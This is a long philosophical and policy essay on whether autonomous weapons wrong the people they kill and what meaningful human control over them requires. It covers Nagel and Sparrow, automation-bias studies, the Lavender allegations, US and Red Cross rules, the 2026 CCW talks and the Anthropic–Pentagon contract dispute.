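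Nagel explains this by describing hostility as a relation between persons. Anyone who treats a person with hostility must be able to justify it by something about that person. He begins with small quarrels. If a taxi driver overcharges you, you may argue about the fare, but mocking his accent or smearing chewing gum on his windshield is out of place. A candidate who thinks her opponent would be a disaster in office still shouldn't use his wife's alcoholism to blackmail him. These attacks target something vulnerable that has nothing to do with the dispute.

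The same holds in war. If a man is throwing grenades at your position and you fire a machine gun at him, Nagel thinks you are treating him as a human being, because you are responding to the danger he poses. If you shoot his wife and children nearby to distract him, you are merely using them. Nagel calls this "Hiroshima on a smaller scale". The principle also limits what soldiers may do to a legitimate target. Flamethrowers cause far more pain and disfigurement than is needed to stop a soldier, so they attack him as a person and not only as a soldier.

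Nagel's general idea, which he admits is rough, is that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude to him in particular, and he should be able to recognise that he is its object. Without this, an attack becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". Nagel tentatively suggests asking whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet can say "It's either you or me", but nobody could have told the people of Hiroshima that burning them was necessary to give their government a reason to surrender.

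Nagel doesn't think these limits settle every case. If the consequences of keeping to them are bad enough, a person may have no choice but to do something terrible. The act would still not be justified, though every alternative may also be wrong. So a critic of autonomous weapons who follows Nagel can admit that an army facing annihilation might use them and still hold that it would be wrong to do so.

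An autonomous weapon could meet part of Nagel's standard. If it attacks a man because he is throwing grenades, it is responding to the right thing about him. But the weapon has no attitude toward him, and perhaps no person does either.

### Sparrow's missing relationship

Sparrow built his 2016 argument on this possibility. He holds that soldiers who apply the rule of distinction have to consider whether the person in front of them has a right not to be attacked. By considering it they acknowledge that person's humanity, even if they then shoot. When a machine selects the target, nobody does this. In steps, the argument is:

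1. Killing an enemy is compatible with respect for him only if someone decides to kill him because of what makes him a legitimate target.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, no one makes that decision.
3. Therefore the killing fails to respect him.

Better sensors wouldn't help, because the objection applies even to a machine that never picks an unlawful target.

Most of the dispute is about the second step, which Sparrow himself doubts. If the weapon is a tool, the officer who launches it can have the required relationship with the people it kills. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does a missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. Whom the weapon will kill may not even be settled at launch, but the same is true of a mine. Sparrow observes that the comparison could make people more uneasy about missiles and mines instead of less uneasy about robots.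 But he thinks it might be unfair to reject only robots when just war theory has not yet rejected other weapons that kill unknown people without risk to the user.

His partial reply is that a machine with some agency of its own might break the link between the officer's intention and the target. He concedes that this requires a richer kind of autonomy than his paper assumes, and that some of the weapons then in development would probably have no agency at all.

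Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016), in a response to Sparrow, called the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". They argued that if an army is permitted to send soldiers somewhere, and could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons instead, then sending the weapons is consistent with respect. This is convincing for the civilians. Villagers living near the target could fairly say that an army that chose the clumsier method cared too little about them. But an enemy soldier gains nothing from a weapon that is better at sparing villagers, unless it is also better at detecting that he has surrendered.

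The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* defends Sparrow against a related reply from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who pointed out that machines would kill people in ways that soldiers are already allowed to. The essay answers that the concern is with what moral agents owe each other, and that nobody claims death by robot is more horrible. This is a fair account of Sparrow's view, but it doesn't deal with the missile officer. He owes the same thing to the people at his coordinates, and they seem to get no more of it than people killed by an autonomous weapon do.

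One could accept the comparison and condemn the missile too. In a footnote, Nagel considers whether modern war has become too large and impersonal to be an acceptable form of hostility, in which case absolutism would in practice mean pacifism. He doesn't pursue the idea, partly because he doubts that a technology determines how it is used. Condemning both weapons is consistent, but it gives no reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular.

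### Conventions and public revulsion

If the weapon is only a means, Sparrow rests his case on convention. Nagel had noted that convention affects what counts as a fitting response. Punching a man who has insulted you can seem relevant to the quarrel because our culture treats a punch as an insult too. Sparrow's example is the mutilation of corpses, which causes the dead no suffering but is a war crime because it expresses contempt for them. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and can change, but the duty to respect dead enemies is much more stable.

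Sparrow thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a profound disrespect for the value of that person's life. If he is right, the officer has a relationship with the people her weapon kills, but a disrespectful one. Defenders of autonomous weapons object that a missile does the same thing to its victims whether it comes from a helicopter or an autonomous aircraft. Sparrow answers that if the aircraft is the officer's means of killing, her weapon is the whole aircraft, and people can object to it even if they accept the missile.

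He wants states to turn this revulsion into law, as they did with chemical weapons. He accepts that his argument will no longer hold if the revulsion fades, as it did with artillery and submarines. But he suspects the revulsion will grow, because people will want to keep a clear line between humans and machines.

Revulsion doesn't always deserve this much weight. Suppose a class of knights found it degrading to be shot by a peasant. An enemy with an army of peasants would still have no duty to take away their guns. Sparrow could reply that the knights felt contempt for peasants, whereas people who recoil from killer robots are concerned for the victims. But then his argument depends on that concern, not on the revulsion, and we have to ask again whether the concern is justified.

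Some conventions bind even people who see no point in them. If an army loses nothing by burying enemy dead facing the direction their religion requires, it ought to do so. It wouldn't have to if the burial party would come under fire. Conventions of respect therefore give armies a reason to avoid autonomous weapons, though probably a modest one that saving many lives could outweigh.

The evidence of revulsion is also weaker than Sparrow suggests. He relied on a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 39 percent strongly opposed weapons that choose and fire at targets by themselves and another 16 percent somewhat opposed them. Carpenter's respondents didn't say why, so they may have been repelled by the idea or may have doubted that the machines would work. A survey that Human Rights Watch published in 2021 did ask for reasons. About 61 percent of respondents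 opposed the weapons, and two-thirds of these opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That is about 40 percent of all respondents, a large share but not enough to show a settled convention.

In survey experiments, researchers vary the description of a weapon to see whether people's answers change. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to use autonomous weapons if they would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later experiment with a large American sample, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more errors than systems with human operators. They found only limited evidence that people who worried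 about human dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

These results fit poorly with the comparison with corpses. Few people would become more tolerant of mutilation if soldiers did it accurately, so opposition that weakens as the error rate falls seems to reflect a concern about safety more than a belief about respect. Some people object however accurate the machine is, and Sparrow's argument fits them better. But most of these studies used American respondents, who are more likely to see their army launch such weapons than to face them. If the wrong lies in what a killing expresses to the victim and the victim's people, the opinions of those likely to face the weapons matter at least as much.

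### Deliberation before each death

Other critics don't want the case to depend on opinion polls. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that the principles of distinction, proportionality and necessity in the laws of war already implicitly require human judgement. He concludes that states and individuals have a duty not to authorise a machine to start using lethal force on its own.

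Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, reached a similar conclusion by arguing from human rights. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) separates whether machines can follow the laws of war from whether they should be making these decisions. He argues that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if machines turn out to be better than people at choosing targets. He draws on the African human rights system, which gives particular importance to a dignified life.

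Asaro is probably right that the people who wrote the rules expected human beings to apply them, since nothing else could at the time. That doesn't show that they would have rejected a machine that reached the same verdicts. His argument is more persuasive about proportionality, where someone has to decide how many civilian lives a target is worth. A commander can decide this in advance for an attack on one bridge this afternoon, but not for a weapon that will roam a province for a month, because the value of each target will change as the war does.

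Heyns's argument fits policing well. The Red Cross blog post *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) makes clear that his best-known remark, that such machines are an "affront to human dignity", was about law enforcement. Police may shoot someone only because of what that person is doing, so an officer has to think about that person before firing. In war, a soldier may shoot a man who is taking a bath simply because he is an enemy soldier. Requiring deliberation about each individual in war therefore goes beyond what the law requires of a rifleman.

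It is also more than artillery crews have ever provided. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) imagines a programmer, Tam, who sets a weapon to attack enemy combatants. Tam has decided that combatants will die, but the weapon picks the first of three, and perhaps nobody will ever find out why it passed over the other two. Leveringhaus compares this with a mortar shell fired at enemy positions. If the shell kills one man and not his neighbour, the only explanation is usually that he was a combatant in the wrong place. Leveringhaus argues that if the mortar doesn't violate the man's dignity, the weapon's choice doesn't either.

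A critic can answer that the mortar operator at least knows what a life is worth. Leveringhaus replies by pointing to the NATO pilots who bombed Serbian targets from 15,000 feet in 1999. He finds it hard to imagine that the value of human life was at the front of their minds as they flew to their coordinates, released their bombs and went home.

The comparison with the mortar overlooks that an autonomous weapon selects whom it kills, whereas chance decides which of the men near a mortar shell will die. Human Rights Watch objects that these weapons' algorithms "reduce people to data points", and warns that biased training data could affect whom they select. Suppose a weapon had learned to attack men with darker skin first. A man it killed might be a lawful target, but he would have a complaint that the mortar's victim doesn't have, because the weapon singled him out for a feature unrelated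 to the threat he posed. This is close to what Nagel finds wrong with mocking the taxi driver's accent. This objection is strong against weapons whose makers can't tell which features they use, but it doesn't apply to a weapon that responds only to gunfire.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that the wrong comes from the machine's lack of motives. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they imagined a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When his country fights a just war against a state where many of them live, he enlists and kills only people he may lawfully kill. Most of us think there is something wrong with sending him, even though his conduct is correct. The three philosophers' explanation is that he doesn't kill for the reasons that make the killing permissible. A machine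 doesn't either, since it can't act for moral reasons.

But the racist is disturbing because of his hatred, and a machine has none. If it can't kill for the right reasons, it can't kill for the wrong ones either. The example supports keeping people with bad motives out of the army, but it doesn't show that every killing needs a good motive.

It also matters whether motives affect the permission to kill. Leveringhaus describes two traditions. In one, which comes from Thomas Aquinas, we judge a killing by the killer's intentions. In the other, to which McMahan belongs, we ask whether the victim has become liable to attack. Suppose a police officer, full of hatred, waits until the last possible moment to shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage. On the second view she has not wronged the gunman, though we might want her to leave the force. This seems right, because hatred is dangerous in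 that it leads people to shoot too early or shoot the wrong person, and here it did neither.

Even on the first view, somebody's intentions lie behind an autonomous weapon. A general who sends it against a garrison acts for a good reason if he does so to stop the shelling of a town, and for a bad one if he does so because he despises the soldiers' religion. He has a motive even though the machine has none. So this argument, like Sparrow's, works only if the killer is the machine rather than the general.

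### The chance of mercy

Leveringhaus's own argument avoids this difficulty. A person ordered to kill can refuse, and soldiers often have. An autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected someone. It removes people from the point where force is used, so no one can revise the decision to kill.

Orwell showed this kind of restraint when he spared the man holding up his trousers. Leveringhaus can agree with Walzer that shooting would have been permissible, since in his view "rights do not always tell the whole moral story". Killing someone may be permissible but undesirable, and pity or mercy can be good reasons to hold back.

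Leveringhaus considers the objection that it is too late to worry about this, because bombers already keep people far from their victims. He replies that a pilot still has to decide whether to press the button. He also accepts that an operator supervising a fast weapon may have almost no chance to override it, and so many accepted weapons are more troubling than people usually think.

Because no right is at stake, he allows trade-offs. If autonomous weapons greatly reduced casualties, an army might be justified in giving up the chance of mercy. He asks only that the gain be large and that the weapons' defenders prove it. This makes his argument weaker than an appeal to dignity but harder to refute, since it applies even if the weapon is a mere tool.

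How much chance of mercy a person loses when a machine replaces a human depends on the setting. Infantrymen who can see an enemy's face sometimes let him go. A submarine crew tracking another submarine by sonar has little to prompt pity, so an autonomous submarine would remove very little of that chance. The freedom that lets soldiers refuse to kill also lets them kill people they were ordered to spare, as Steven Green did when he murdered civilians in Iraq.

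Refusal matters most when the order is criminal, though Leveringhaus stresses a different case. When Rommel burned Hitler's order to kill prisoners, he was refusing to take part in murder, not showing mercy. An army of machines would have carried it out unless someone had refused to write or load the program. Prisoners have a right not to be killed, and they are safer if many people have to cooperate in killing them.

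### Whether the critics idealise soldiers

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks arguments like these flatter human beings. In a 2023 article on the concept of "the human" in the debate, he says critics treat humans as good in themselves, assuming that only humans have morality, suffer, take risks and can kill with dignity. He argues that when it comes to obeying the laws of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution", because soldiers are prone to many biases, including overconfidence, stereotyping and looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

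Heller also denies that the machine makes the kind of decision critics fear. People program it and decide what kinds of target it will attack, even if they can't know each target in advance. He cites the Captor mine as an earlier example, along with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers, without knowing who is there, shoot into a place where enemies may be hiding. His most basic complaint is that an objection based on duty would forbid the weapons even if they led to fewer civilian deaths and less suffering.

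Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that no critic they know of bases their argument on soldiers being good, or even mostly good. The laws of war suit flawed people because they were written with human abilities and failings in mind. Schwarz and Renic accept that a machine doesn't decide as a person does, and consider this a reason to keep it out of a role that has always rested on human judgement. They deny that setting a weapon's targets in advance is the same as deciding to kill at the moment of the attack. Soldiers who fire into a treeline may not know who is there, but they understand what it means to kill them.

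Schwarz and Renic are right that the demand for respect doesn't presuppose good soldiers. We expect judges to be impartial even though we know that many are biased. But this only partly answers Heller. If the machine doesn't decide anything in the morally important sense, then the people who launched it presumably did, and they too understand what it means to kill whoever is in the treeline. Schwarz and Renic need to explain why that understanding must be present when the shot is fired and not when the order is given, since a gunner's order also comes before the shell lands.

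Schwarz and Renic's argument is stronger when they examine Heller's evidence about machines. One of his figures, 94.78 percent accuracy in recognising objects, comes from a company's own material. Another, nearly 95 percent accuracy in detecting weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed weapons in places like hotels and shopping malls. Schwarz and Renic point out that soldiers hide, wear camouflage and try to deceive the enemy's sensors, and that weather and poor light make detection even harder. Their view that AI is useful mainly for narrow, clearly defined tasks is now out of date, since general-purpose models do long and varied work, but a test in a shopping mall is still poor evidence of how a system would perform on a battlefield.

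In an earlier article, *Crimes of dispassion* (2023), the same two scholars argued that autonomous killing also dehumanises the people who carry it out. Routine and official approval wear down their moral restraint, and the technology strengthens both effects. If they are right, this matters even when the weapon is only a tool, because an officer who has stopped thinking of her enemies as people can't show them the respect that Nagel requires. It would also be a reason to worry about the crews of piloted drones and long-range guns.

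Leveringhaus finds none of the arguments from dignity decisive and thinks recklessness is the better objection. He imagines a robot on occupation duty that learns from one child with a rock to treat all children as threats. An army that used such a robot in a town, knowing it might learn something like this, would wrong the children there, and we can explain why without a theory about machines and decisions.

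## What counts as a human decision to kill?

According to premise C1, a human who controls and understands an attack provides what a machine lacks, namely permission to kill and a person who can answer for the killing. But an army can involve a human in an attack without giving them much control or understanding, so anyone who accepts the premise still has to say how much that person must do.

Take a mortar team that is shelling a town from an orchard. An army could attack it in at least four ways.

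1. A pilot watches the orchard through a drone's camera, picks out the team and steers a bomb onto it.
2. Software searches drone video and intercepted phone signals, marks the team as a likely target and recommends an attack. An officer approves it.
3. A drone finds the team by itself and will attack in ten seconds unless a supervisor presses a button to stop it.
4. An officer sends a drone to search the orchard for half an hour and attack any mortar that is firing. Nobody watches it.

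The human choice gets further from the deaths as the list goes on. The software that recommends an attack is a decision-support system, because a person still gives the order. The drones that find the team by themselves are autonomous weapons, even if a supervisor is watching. The Pentagon draws similar lines. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if the weapon can attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains.

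The same drone can belong to more than one category. Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. An army could drop that step by changing its rules, so we couldn't learn how much the operator decides by looking at the drone.

Strand A concerns who makes the decision to kill. The pilot clearly makes it, and so does the approving officer if she really judges the proposal. For the other two attacks, the answer depends on whether the drone is a tool or the killer. If it is only a tool, an officer who sends it to one orchard for half an hour has decided to attack the mortar team. If it is the killer, even a careful officer hasn't made the decision to kill, and a supervisor who doesn't press the button has only let the drone kill.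 Strand B instead concerns whether somebody had enough control and knowledge to answer for the deaths.

| Human role | Strand A | Strand B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the individual | Satisfied | Satisfied if the person had adequate information |
| Approving a proposed target | Satisfied if the person really judges the proposal | Satisfied if the person had the time and evidence to reject it |
| Supervising with a veto | Satisfied only if the weapon is a tool | Satisfied if the supervisor could have stopped the attack, or if whoever launched the weapon can answer for it |
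| Setting area, time and target type | Satisfied only if the weapon is a tool and the limits are tight | Satisfied if the limits are tight and the weapon is well tested |

A choice made closer to the death isn't always a better one. The officer who sends the drone out alone may have spent an hour studying the orchard and making sure the farmhouse was empty, while the officer who approves the software's proposal may have looked at it for fifteen seconds.

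But early choices go out of date. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that scouts detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those tanks.

### Tracking and tracing

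Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of control that doesn't depend on how close the person is to the attack. Their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control what they do if their actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to systems made up of people and machines, and set two conditions:

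- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its conduct can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who is in a position to understand what it can do and to see that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

We can apply both conditions to the drone that searches the orchard alone. The officer who sends it wants to stop the shelling, but she also has reasons to spare civilians and soldiers who surrender. To test tracking, we change the facts and check whether the drone's behaviour changes with them. If the mortar crew leaves, the drone finds no mortar firing and flies home. But if it can detect only muzzle flashes and metal tubes, it will still attack when the crew raises its hands beside a mortar that has just fired, or when children run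 through the trees. Its behaviour then tracks her reason to stop the shelling but not her reasons to spare people.

She could fix this without better software by posting an observer who can see the orchard and call off the drone by radio. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count the observer as part of the system.

Suppose that the drone sometimes mistakes the glow of a cooking fire for a muzzle flash. An engineer at the factory knows this but doesn't know where the army will use the drone. The officer knows that families cook outdoors in the orchard, but nobody has told her about this fault. Together they know enough to foresee a disaster, but neither could have foreseen it alone, so tracing fails. Tracing succeeds if the engineer describes the fault in the manual and the officer reads it.

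Attacks by human crews can fail these conditions too. Humans commanded and carried out the attack on the hospital at Kunduz, but the operation as a whole didn't respond to the fact that the building was on a list of places not to attack.

This account is a good guide for people who design weapons or write orders, but the word "relevant" causes a problem. A weapon that reliably carried out a general's order to kill prisoners would respond to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that those aren't moral reasons. But then the weapon would be outside meaningful human control just because the general was wicked, which is odd, since it did exactly what he wanted. It seems better to say that he controlled it and used it to commit a crime.

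The conditions also fit strand B better than strand A. Tracing identifies someone who can answer for the attack, and tracking makes it fair to ask them to. But neither condition satisfies a critic who thinks each enemy is owed a human decision about him, because both allow software to select him as a target as long as its selection responds to the right reasons.

### How approval becomes nominal

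A person's approval of a proposed target is nominal if they would have approved almost anything that appeared on the screen. Requiring approval may therefore be a less safe compromise than it looks, even though no one dies until a person gives the order.

Human approval can become a formality without anyone intending it. If software proposes a hundred targets a day, an officer who spends an hour on each will need 100 hours to review one day's list, so her superiors will tell her to go faster. The evidence she sees may come from the same software, so she has little to check it against. And if she rejects a real target, her own side may suffer for it the next day, whereas she may never learn that a target she approved was a mistake.

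Another reason is automation bias, the psychological tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence points the other way. In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had more than 500 people play the operator of an armed drone. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or allies. One of the pictures then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which kind it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

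The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with people, they changed their minds 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent on their first answers to about 50 percent on their final ones.

The participants weren't soldiers, and real targeting software should do much better than chance, so deferring to it can be sensible. An army needs to know whether people notice when generally good software is wrong. A 2025 medical trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues comes closer to testing that. They gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who already had training in AI. All the doctors could consult a language model's advice as well as their usual sources, but for half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent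 for the doctors who got sound advice. The trial was small, but the doctors had good reason to be careful and were free to ignore the model.

People who know a little about AI may be more likely to trust it too much than people who know nothing about it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more still. Training might therefore help, although the doctors' results suggest that it won't solve the problem by itself.

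### The allegations about Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns the Israeli army's campaign in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that the army let officers rely on the system's lists after it checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct.

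One of the officers said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said the main check on suspected junior militants was confirming that the target was a man.

The army denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules.

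Outsiders can't settle this from anonymous testimony and an official statement. The accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because the army described what its rules required and the officers described what they did. Both can be true if the rules required an independent check and tired officers spent only 20 seconds on it.

If the officers are right, they based their approvals on almost nothing about the person except his sex. At an error rate of 10 percent, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 wrong ones, though the army didn't attack everyone on the list. There is still no responsibility gap, because whoever decided that 90 percent accuracy and 20 seconds of review were enough could fairly be held responsible for the results. But although a human being approved every target, no one made a real judgement about each man before the attack.

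Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, so a ban on such weapons wouldn't affect it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring the software under the rules for testing weapons, but it wouldn't give the officer more time.

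### Blame for the nearest person

An officer who approves targets in 20 seconds might also take the blame when one of them is wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's 2019 paper of the same name, a human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

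One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Years of automated flying had prepared them badly for this. In both cases the people at the controls made mistakes, but much of the public blame fell on them rather than on the designs that had made those mistakes likely.

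An army worried about responsibility gaps may be tempted to create a crumple zone by giving a lieutenant at a screen ten seconds to veto each attack. Someone could then be named as responsible for every death, which might satisfy a careless reading of strand B. But B2 requires that the person have enough control and knowledge to answer *fairly* for the death, and the lieutenant has too little of both. The people who chose the ten-second limit are more to blame.

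The political theorist Elke Schwarz, who with Renic defended critics of autonomous weapons against Heller, doubts that better arrangements can restore human control. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021), Schwarz argues that people who work inside such a system come to see the world as the system presents it. The system turns human beings into patterns of data, presents each pattern as a problem to act on, and works faster than anyone can think. An operator who has adapted to it has little room left to act as a moral agent, so adding a human doesn't restore the moral agency that the technology removed.

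The experiments on automation bias support part of this, but they suggest that the effect depends on the person and the setting. An army could require officers to write down their own judgement before they see the software's, or add known errors to the list to check who is paying attention. Schwarz could reply that armies buy the software for its speed, and that a rule giving officers more time would remove much of that benefit. This is probably the hardest practical problem for anyone who relies on human approval.

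Kate Devitt, who works on the ethics of military robots, accepts that people can't deliberate at machine speed and proposes that they decide earlier. Her 2023 paper, *Meaningful Human Command*, bases this proposal on the advance care directive, in which a patient sets out which treatments doctors may give if she later can't speak for herself. In Devitt's "advance control directive", commanders would decide, while they had time to think and take advice, what an autonomous weapon would be allowed to do when no one could make a decision.

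In the orchard case, the commander might sign a directive permitting an attack on a firing mortar between 2:00 and 2:30 a.m., but only if an observer had found the farmhouse empty within the hour before the attack. The directive would forbid any other attack. This would avoid the crumple zone, because the person who answered for the attack would also have set its terms.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a patient consents to what is done to her body and the mortar team does not. But Devitt needs the comparison only to show that a decision can still belong to a person who made it earlier. Gubrud would disagree, since he denies that commanders can accept responsibility in advance for circumstances they can't fully anticipate. His objection is strong against a directive that covers a province for a month but weak against one that covers an orchard for half an hour. An officer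 who wrote the narrower directive would have decided more than one who spent 20 seconds on a target.

### Three official formulas

Governments and the Red Cross have tried to define the human role. In 2019 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the United Nations talks take place, endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". An army therefore can't blame a killing on the drone. But the principle doesn't specify who is accountable or how much control that person needs, and an army could claim to satisfy it with any of the four attacks on the orchard.

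The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Operators must be able to understand the controls and switch the weapon's functions on and off. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input. These requirements come close to what Devitt wants.

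The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed vehicles or drones from incoming objects are exempt from this review, and the directive doesn't apply to mines. So the Pentagon could lawfully send a drone to search the orchard on its own if senior officials had approved that type.

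Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what level of judgement is "appropriate" or who decides. American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016, according to Just Security, by saying that the right level varies with the setting. A gun that shoots down missiles at sea does need less supervision than a drone over a town, but someone still has to say what each setting requires, or an army can call whatever it does appropriate.

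On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, so parts of the 2023 wording may already be out of date. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility".

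The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for more. Since 2021 it has called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict. It wants states to let the rest target only objects that are military by nature, limit the duration and area of their use, keep them away from civilians and require a person who can step in. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states during the November talks to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

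Under the ICRC's rules, the orchard drone might be lawful if it targeted a mortar, no civilians were in the orchard, and somebody could call it off. It would be illegal if it targeted the mortar's crew. The same soldiers might die in either case, but a mortar is easier to identify than a soldier and can't surrender, so the rule reduces the risk of the crime in Sparrow's example.

### The Geneva conference

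The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference. Jurist reported that they gave a group of government experts a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Conference president Julien Thöni said the experts should work out which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states could regulate.

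A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the case for a binding treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a treaty or were open to negotiating one. Their main argument was that the people who wrote the laws of war didn't have automated targeting decisions in mind. They also fear that the weapons will spread before any rules exist, which is why campaigners called the outcome "watered-down".

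Russia answered that existing law already covers autonomous technology. It had argued earlier that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms, partly because of its rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a worry among senior American officials that the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. Reuters (2026), in *'Killer robots'*, also listed Israel among the opponents.

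Russia is right that existing law applies. An army that bombs surrendering soldiers breaks the law whatever weapon it uses. But existing law sets no minimum time for an officer to look at a target and no limit on how many hours a drone may search alone, and the four attacks differ on these points. The American worry about rivals is a reason to want a treaty that binds them too, provided that states can check each other's compliance. Checking would be difficult, since changing a drone's settings could turn it from supervised to unsupervised.

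The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block the experts' text in 2028. Reuters noted that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to start again outside the CCW. A treaty made there could be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the main makers of these weapons might stay out.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

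In 2026 the American defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic argued over autonomous weapons. Anthropic had provided its model Claude to the department under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

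The company's chief executive explained the refusal publicly on February 26. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and attack of targets. He did not call them wrong in principle and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but he said current AI systems weren't reliable enough to power them and the guardrails they would need didn't exist. He said the company had offered to help improve the systems' reliability, but the department had not accepted.

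The department's reasons were mainly about who makes military decisions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces a February 27 post by Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". He ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work.

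His under secretary, Emil Michael, added in a memorandum that AI models can be manipulated and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also wrote that the company had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he based this claim on a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to its limits.

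Anthropic denied wanting any such role, saying in a later statement that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. So in practice the parties were arguing about who could rule out such uses.

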